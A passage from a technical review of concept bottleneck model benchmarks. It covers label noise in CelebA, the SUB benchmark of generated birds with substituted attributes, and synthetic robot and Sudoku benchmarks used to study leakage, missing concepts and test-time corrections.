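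The model did much better on some attributes than on others. For "mustache", the reviewers sided with the model on 79 images and with CelebA on 14, but for "mouth slightly open", they sided with the model on 100 and with CelebA on 141. Using the better source for each attribute would raise agreement with the majority to 92.4 percent.

Debole and colleagues compared labels from three vision-language models with existing ones. On CelebA, the best average precision, roughly the share of a model's answers that the existing labels confirm, was 69 percent. The researchers treat CelebA's labels as correct, but when a model and CelebA disagree, either may be wrong. The labels in Shapes3D are more certain because it consists of computer-generated scenes with known colours and shapes, yet the best precision there was only 32 percent. The researchers suggest that precision was low because such images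 differ too much from the models' training data.

They also trained concept models on this kind of supervision and had them predict "male" on CelebA. These models predicted the class at least as well as an ordinary CBM, but their concept AUC was between 0.32 and 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the CBM. An AUC well below 0.5 would normally mean that a model ranks images backwards, so the absolute values are doubtful. Still, the CBM was clearly better at predicting concepts but no better at predicting the class.

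Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. They scored concepts by mean average precision, which is 100 percent when a model ranks every image with a concept above every image without it. On CelebA, four models that got their concepts from vision-language models scored between 27 and 46 percent, and five trained on CelebA's labels scored between 58 and 73 percent. Task accuracy was about the same for both groups, at 31 to 42 percent for the first and 34 to 42 percent for the second.

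The test labels probably exaggerate the gap in concept scores, because they reward models for having learned the company's habits.

LLaVA-NeXT and the models that Debole and colleagues tested are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Current models should make fewer clear mistakes, but vague attributes such as "pale skin" would still need a definition first.

### Overlap among correct labels

None of these repairs changes which photographs are in the dataset, so none can separate attributes that really do occur together. Correcting random errors even makes the overlap stronger. If two attributes are each present in half of the images, and each label is wrong at random with probability e, then

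measured correlation = true correlation × (1 − 2e)²

If the true correlation is 0.8 and 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the measured correlation is 0.51. Cleaning the labels brings it back to 0.8.

Cleaning the labels can weaken a correlation that the annotators created. If they marked cheekbones as high because a person was smiling, relabeling the images by bone structure would reduce the correlation between the "high cheekbones" and "smiling" labels.

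Dropping attributes reduces overlap only if it removes at least one attribute from an overlapping pair. The 20 attributes that Sinha and colleagues kept still include mustache, goatee, sideburns and "male", as well as both smiling and high cheekbones. Recording uncertainty does not reduce overlap either, because an annotator's doubt about a blurred necktie does not change who is wearing it.

Machine labels may add further overlap if the labelling model infers one attribute from another. Debole and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each predicted concept was related to only one labelled concept. On CelebA, an ordinary CBM scored 0.74, and one trained on a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers scored 0.39.

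Choosing different photographs would address the overlap directly, but CelebA has too few images of the rare combinations. Only about 29 training images show neckties on people not labelled male, so a subset with equal numbers of all four combinations of "necktie" and "male" would have about 116 images.

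## Benchmarks in which the concepts are controlled

Researchers who can't find enough photographs of a rare combination of properties can generate images of it. If a program draws each image from a list of properties, the list provides the correct labels, so nobody has to decide whether a nose counts as pointy. Researchers can also choose which properties occur together and how often. Generated images avoid most of the labelling problems in CelebA and CUB, but results on them may not hold for photographs.

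### Images with independent properties

The simplest controlled benchmarks come from research on disentanglement, which tries to make a network represent each property of an image separately. dSprites contains 737,280 small black-and-white drawings, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Shapes3D contains 480,000 scenes of an object in a room, one for every combination of ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes, four shapes and 15 viewing angles. Because each combination appears exactly once, the properties are independent in both datasets.

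When the concepts in a benchmark vary independently, a detector that uses one as a proxy for another scores poorly. The lipstick detector described earlier would do well on CelebA's heavy makeup label, but a detector that judged object shape by wall colour on Shapes3D would do no better than guessing.

For the same reason, a model trained on Shapes3D gains nothing from a proxy and is unlikely to learn one. Its success on Shapes3D doesn't show what it would learn from CelebA, where proxies raise accuracy. A model can also score highly on such simple images despite serious leakage, as Parisini and colleagues found with pictures of coloured shapes.

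FunnyBirds, a dataset from 2023, consists of imaginary birds that a program assembles from separate parts. The program can remove or swap a part, so researchers can check whether an explanation of a model's prediction identifies the parts that affected it. Researchers also choose which birds to assemble, so they can make the parts independent or correlated to any degree. Heidemann and colleagues used a comparable dataset to study how correlation affects concept models.

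However, a researcher has to train a model on these imaginary birds before testing it on them, so the result doesn't apply to the many models already trained on CUB. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more natural images for testing those models.

### Birds with one attribute replaced

Bader and colleagues suspected that a CBM trained on CUB identifies the species and then outputs the concepts listed for that species. Koh and colleagues had tested their CBM only on species from its training set, where this would go unnoticed. SUB (Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds) instead shows birds with one attribute that their species lacks. In the paper's opening example, a Blue Jay has a yellow crown, but a CBM predicts exactly the concepts of an ordinary Blue Jay, including a blue crown.

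The images come from FLUX, a generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. When Bader and colleagues prompted FLUX for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary Blue Jay. They therefore generated two images together from the same noise, one of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of "a bird" with a yellow crown, which FLUX produces easily.

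At each step, the generator estimates the noise in both images. Where the two estimates are most alike, the method replaces them with their average, and elsewhere each image keeps its own. For colours and shapes, the share of the image that it averages is

share = ((t − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2))¹⁰

Here t falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). The method averages everything while t is above 0.9, 35 percent at t = 0.83, only 0.1 percent at t = 0.55, and nothing below 0.2. The two images therefore start with a common layout and then develop almost independently. Bader and colleagues kept the Blue Jay and discarded the other bird.

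They applied this method to 33 species, chosen because a bird classifier had recognised all 20 trial images of each, and to 45 candidate attributes. For each of the 1,485 pairs of species and attribute, they generated 500 images and kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores for the new attribute from a vision-language model. They removed pairs with too few usable images, as well as attributes that four volunteers judged correct in less than 90 percent of a sample. The final set has 768 pairs with 50 images each, or 38,400 images in total.

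Descriptions of SUB differ on the number of attributes. One version of the paper's abstract gives 45, which is the number of candidates before filtering, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure. The *SUB* abstract in the conference proceedings and the project page of Bader and colleagues give 32, and the paper's appendix lists 32 by name, not including yellow crown. A passage on the evaluation gives 33, probably because the number of attributes was confused with the number of species. Only 17 of the 32 are among the 112 concepts that CUB models usually predict, so concept models are scored on just those 17.

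### Scores on SUB

Each model gets two scores. S⁺ is the share of images for which it predicts the new attribute is present, and S⁻ is the share for which it predicts the replaced attribute is absent. The table shows some of Bader and colleagues' results, with the mean of the two scores added.

| Model | Training labels | S⁺ | S⁻ | Mean | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% | 81.3% |
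| CBM, trained independently | class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 96.7% |
| CBM, trained jointly | class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% | 96.9% |
| CBM, one network per concept | class-level | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 79.4% |
| CBM, trained independently | instance-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% | 85.3% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% | – |

People identified the new attribute in 94.0 percent of cases, while the best concept model, a CEM, detected it in 45.7 percent, less than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A slight difference between the two tasks can't explain this 48-point gap. People chose one option from a group, such as all the crown colours, whereas the models made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each concept.

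The comparison with a coin toss has limited value because a model that always predicted "absent" would score 0 on S⁺ and 100 on S⁻. The CBM with one network per concept came very close to those scores. Coin tosses and constant answers both average 50 percent across the two scores. The CEM averaged 66.5 percent, so it detected some of the changes even though its S⁺ was below 50.

A model that recognised the original species and copied its concept list would score 0 on both measures, because the list lacks the new attribute and includes the old one. The CBMs trained on class-level labels did not do this consistently, since they dropped the old attribute about half the time. They may have detected part of the change, or they may have matched the altered bird to another species with a different list. Their means of 44 to 46 percent are slightly worse than chance, but that could also happen if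 the removed attributes were more common in CUB than the added ones.

In Alshami and colleagues' later tests for CBM-Bench, six concept models scored between 28.3 and 33.9 percent on S⁺ and between 50.2 and 61.2 percent on S⁻. Their CEM scored 32.6 and 52.3 percent, far below the earlier CEM's 45.7 and 87.2 percent. The earlier CEM seems to have been unusual. Its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3 percent, barely higher than that of the CBM that almost always predicted "absent", while the CEM in CBM-Bench reached 96 percent. The earlier S⁺ score of 45.7 percent may therefore overstate how well CEMs usually detect new combinations.

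Training on class-level labels is a likely cause of the low scores, since *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* showed how these labels let a model infer every concept from the species. But training on instance-level labels helped only partly, raising the independently trained CBM's S⁻ by 22 points and lowering its S⁺ by 8. Four CBMs trained on graded labels, which reflect how certain the annotators were, detected the new attribute only 6 to 13 percent of the time. Labels below 1 may have kept many of these models' predictions under the threshold for "present".

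Bader and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, such as CLIP, that had not been trained on CUB's concept labels. The models chose one attribute from each group or "none", so guessing would identify the new attribute 9.3 percent of the time. The best model identified it 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Depending on the model, they still chose the replaced attribute for 18 to 27 percent of images. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that unusual combinations of attributes are difficult even for models trained without class-level labels.

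### Whether only one attribute changes

SUB is meant to change one attribute and leave the rest of the bird as it was, but the volunteers did not always recognise the original species. They judged more than half of the images faithful for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90 percent for only ten. Bader and colleagues reply that the new attribute must be visible but the species need not always be, because they use many species to show the attribute in varied combinations.

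That is a fair defence of S⁺ as a test of detection, but it weakens the claim that a failure comes from a single change. If the generator also altered the bird's body or beak, the image would be unfamiliar in several ways.

Klotz and colleagues raise a related objection, that SUB doesn't show the same bird before and after the change. Their synCUB dataset does. An image editor changes one attribute of a bird while keeping its pose and background, and people remove the failed edits. For a yes-or-no prediction, one can then compute

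score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

where a change from "no" to "yes" counts as 1 and the reverse as −1. A perfect detector would score 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that copied the species' list for both images would score 0, and so would one that always predicted "absent". This avoids the main difficulty with S⁺ and S⁻, which depend heavily on how readily a model predicts "present". Klotz and colleagues used their score on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, but it would work equally well for the concept predictions of a CBM.

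### Robots with a known rule

SUB tests only concept predictions, since it is unclear what species a Blue Jay with a pink crown should be. In the same paper as their survey of datasets, Skirzyński and colleagues created a benchmark in which each image also has a well-defined class. It consists of cartoon robots with nine body parts. Seven parts have two options each, such as a round or square head, while the hands have six shapes and the feet ten. This gives 2⁷ × 6 × 10 = 7,680 possible robots, all of which the benchmark's program can draw.

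Each robot is either a "Glorp" or a "Drent". In the main experiments, the program computes a score from the parts, counting 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5

It then draws the class at random with

probability of Glorp = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score))

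For example, a robot with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet, and knees, but none of the other features, scores 12 + 8 − 3 − 16.5 = 0.5 and has an 89 percent probability of being a Glorp. With flat feet, it would score −7.5 and would almost certainly be a Drent.

Researchers can change the rule, how often each robot appears, and the size of the pictures, which determines whether small parts are visible. They can describe the robots in text and leave a part vague or unmentioned. To study missing labels, they can delete each concept label with a fixed probability, or delete "present" labels three times as often as "absent" ones. They can also choose how detailed the concepts are, either labeling the feet only as pointy or flat or giving each of the ten foot shapes its own label.

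### A concept missing from the list

The main comparison imitates people choosing concepts from a limited sample. The 3,800 training robots had only six of the ten foot shapes, while the 10,000 test robots had all ten. Skirzyński and colleagues trained one CBM on seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet are pointy. For another, they replaced that concept with six separate ones for the foot shapes in the training sample, as someone who had seen only those robots might, which gave 12 concepts in total. They also trained models on those 12 concepts with labels from CLIP, and on 12 concepts written by a language model.

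The table gives task accuracy before and after corrections. The method selected robots whose predicted class seemed likely to change with a correction, and "full correction" means correcting every concept of those robots. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88 percent.

| Concepts and labels | CBM before | CBM after full correction | CEM before | CEM after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
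| From the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Listed from the sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 85.2% |

With the rule's concepts, the corrected CBM beat the ordinary network by four points and came close to the best result possible without elbows, which the rule uses but Skirzyński and colleagues left off the concept list. Elbows determine which class is more likely for about 16 percent of all robots, and without them a model can be right on only about 55 percent of those. If the test robots have all combinations in equal numbers, the highest possible accuracy with these seven concepts is about 93 percent.

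When the concepts were listed from the sample, the CBM stayed two points below the ordinary network even after full correction. Four in ten test robots had a foot shape that was not on the list. For these robots, the correct value of all six foot concepts is "no" whether the feet are pointy or flat, so correcting the concepts gives the class predictor no information about which shape the feet have. The CBM classified 77 percent of these robots correctly and 92 percent of the others. The same calculation from the rule gives about 77 percent as the highest accuracy any model could reach on these robots without information on whether the feet are pointy.

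Every label in this experiment was correct, and the failure came entirely from the choice of concepts. On CelebA or CUB, such a failure would be hard to distinguish from the effect of wrong labels.

A CEM can pass extra information through its vectors, so it might have made up for the missing concept. The vectors did contain the information, since a simple classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat feet with 99 percent accuracy. But when Skirzyński and colleagues trained that classifier on robots with familiar feet, its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones ranged from 30 to 90 percent across four runs. The CEM had therefore encoded the new foot shapes in a way that its class predictor, trained only on the old ones, could not use reliably.

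### Corrections that make the prediction worse

With CLIP's labels, full correction lowered the CBM's accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 percent, close to chance for two equally common classes. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" the concepts with the model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. This changed no concept from present to absent or back, yet accuracy on the selected robots fell by 11.3 points on average, compared with 14.7 points when they used the true values. Most of the drop therefore came from removing the extra information in the unrounded predictions, known as leakage. The remaining 3.4 points may reflect the difference between CLIP's labels and the true ones.

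The CEM's accuracy hardly changed, partly because the method selected only about 5 percent of the robots for correction, so this stability isn't evidence that its concepts were sound.

The same effect appeared on photographs. Using 25 bird species from CUB and the annotators' original answers, Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy from 39.6 to 70.6 percent. It lowered accuracy from 84.8 to 44.5 percent in a model that got its concepts from CLIP. These figures come from a single training run. On a skin-lesion dataset labeled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised accuracy by 14.8 points with the clinicians' concepts and lowered it by 0.9 points with CLIP's.

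The robot pictures also show that a corrector's average accuracy can be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model that looked at the pictures. Both gave the right value for about 80 percent of the concepts, but the CBM gained 42 percent of the possible improvement from the expert and only 11 percent from the language model. The expert was equally accurate on every concept, whereas the language model was right about knees only half the time. Knees were barely visible in the small pictures, so the CBM needed help with them most often. Swapping only the answers about knees reversed the two results.

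### Sudoku boards

The second benchmark in the paper is to determine whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 block, and each concept is present if that group contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 concepts are present. These labels are fully objective, since anyone can check them by counting.

The row, column and block concepts are not independent, because every cell belongs to one of each. Changing one digit on a valid board therefore breaks all three. Some concepts can also be deduced from others. If all nine rows are correct, the board contains each digit nine times. If eight columns are also correct, they use up eight copies of each digit, so the ninth column must be correct too. A model could soundly infer the state of the last column in this way without checking the column itself.

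Skirzyński and colleagues used this task to measure how much checking a model could take over from people. They required 99 percent accuracy on the boards that a model classified itself and let it pass the rest to a person. Without any corrections, the CBM classified 80 percent of the boards and an ordinary network 3 percent. They think the CBM benefits from learning the constraints separately from the rule that combines them. But the CBM's network, unlike the ordinary one, was also built to group the cells by row, column and block, so the concepts may not explain the whole difference.

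Small errors matter because a single one can make a valid board look invalid. If each concept prediction were wrong independently 1 percent of the time, a board would have at least one error with probability

1 − 0.99²⁷ = 24%

At a concept error rate of 3 percent, 56 percent of the boards would contain an error. Similarly, when the images in the experiments were less sharp, concept accuracy fell by only a few points, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half. The CBM then classified only 59 percent of the boards without help.

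### Objections to artificial benchmarks

The robots are two-colour drawings of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes the task simpler than any in a hospital. Skirzyński and colleagues accept that models may be less accurate on real data than in their tests, and they warn against treating a good result as evidence that a model is safe to use.

SUB looks more realistic, but its images may contain traces of the generator that confuse a model trained on photographs. Bader and colleagues compared each model's SUB scores with its accuracy on CUB photographs. Testing the models on generated birds with their usual attributes would have shown how much of the drop in scores came from the generator. An ordinary bird classifier recognised every trial image of the 33 species, which is some evidence that the generator is not the main problem. The filtering should also have made the test easier, because it favoured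 images in which the new attribute was obvious to a vision-language model.

Skirzyński and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that their benchmarks are meant "to diagnose models rather than rank them". A researcher can change one setting at a time and so trace a failure to its cause. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to apply to a real task when the same cause is present there. For example, their Sudoku results should apply to checking official forms, where every section has to be complete.

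This reply is convincing for the CLIP labels, where leakage was identified as the cause and the same effect was then found on two real datasets. It doesn't justify expecting the same percentages on other data. For example, a four-point lead over an ordinary network on robots is no reason to expect the same lead on x-rays.

Alshami and colleagues also describe their measures as a diagnostic profile, not a ranking, but their table of SUB results still marks the best model. That ranking means almost nothing, because the top two S⁺ scores are 33.88 and 33.86 percent, and another model's score has a reported spread of 18 points. The results are more useful as a diagnosis, because all six models fail in much the same way.

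### Independent concepts or adjustable dependence

A more basic objection is that real concepts are rarely independent. Blue Jays don't have pink crowns, and if someone only wants to name ordinary birds, it does no harm for a model to infer the crown from the rest of the body. But a person who reads "blue crown" as a report about the crown will be misled when a bird doesn't fit the pattern. Whether failing on SUB matters therefore depends on what the concept predictions are for, and it matters a great deal if people are supposed to check and correct them.

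Independence is most useful in the test set. Suppose two concepts are each present in half of the images and have the same value in a share s of them. A model predicts the first concept correctly on most images, but on a share w it uses the second concept as a proxy. Its concept accuracy is then

accuracy = 1 − w(1 − s)

Suppose a concept and its proxy agree in 90 percent of test images. A model that follows the proxy on a random 40 percent of images, and labels the concept correctly on the rest, will be 96 percent accurate. On images where the two concepts are independent and agree in 50 percent of cases, the same model's accuracy falls to 80 percent. The drop shows how much the model depends on the proxy.

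Testing on independent concepts can reveal proxies only if the concepts were correlated during training. If they were independent in training as well, the model will probably learn no proxy and the test will find none. SUB roughly meets this condition, since models are trained on CUB's usual combinations and tested on unusual ones. But the correlations in CUB are fixed, so nobody can check whether a model would have done better if, say, wing and tail colour had been less strongly linked.

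Researchers can answer that with a benchmark that lets them adjust the dependence between concepts. They could train a model on data where two concepts agree 50, 70, 90 and 99 percent of the time and test each version on data where the concepts are independent. Parisini and colleagues varied dependence in a similar way when they tested leakage scores. Researchers could also run this test with the robots, because they can set how often every combination appears. In their main experiments, however, Skirzyński and colleagues used this control only to change how common each foot shape was, so their results provide little evidence about overlap between different body parts.

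Making all the concepts independent would also be unfair to stochastic CBMs, because their ability to adjust related predictions after a correction would have no value. If the concepts have a known dependence, a researcher can calculate how much each prediction should change and compare the model's adjustment with that. As with the face labels, the right adjustment depends on where the dependence comes from. Confirming one foot shape should always rule out the other nine, but a dependence that the researcher chose between antennae and knees is useful only if the test robots share it.

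Researchers cannot remove dependence between concepts that follows from logic, as on the Sudoku boards. They also cannot cover every combination when there are many concepts. A program can draw all 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no concepts many times over, but the 112 concepts of CUB have 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations. With that many concepts, researchers have to choose which dependences to vary and leave the rest as they are.
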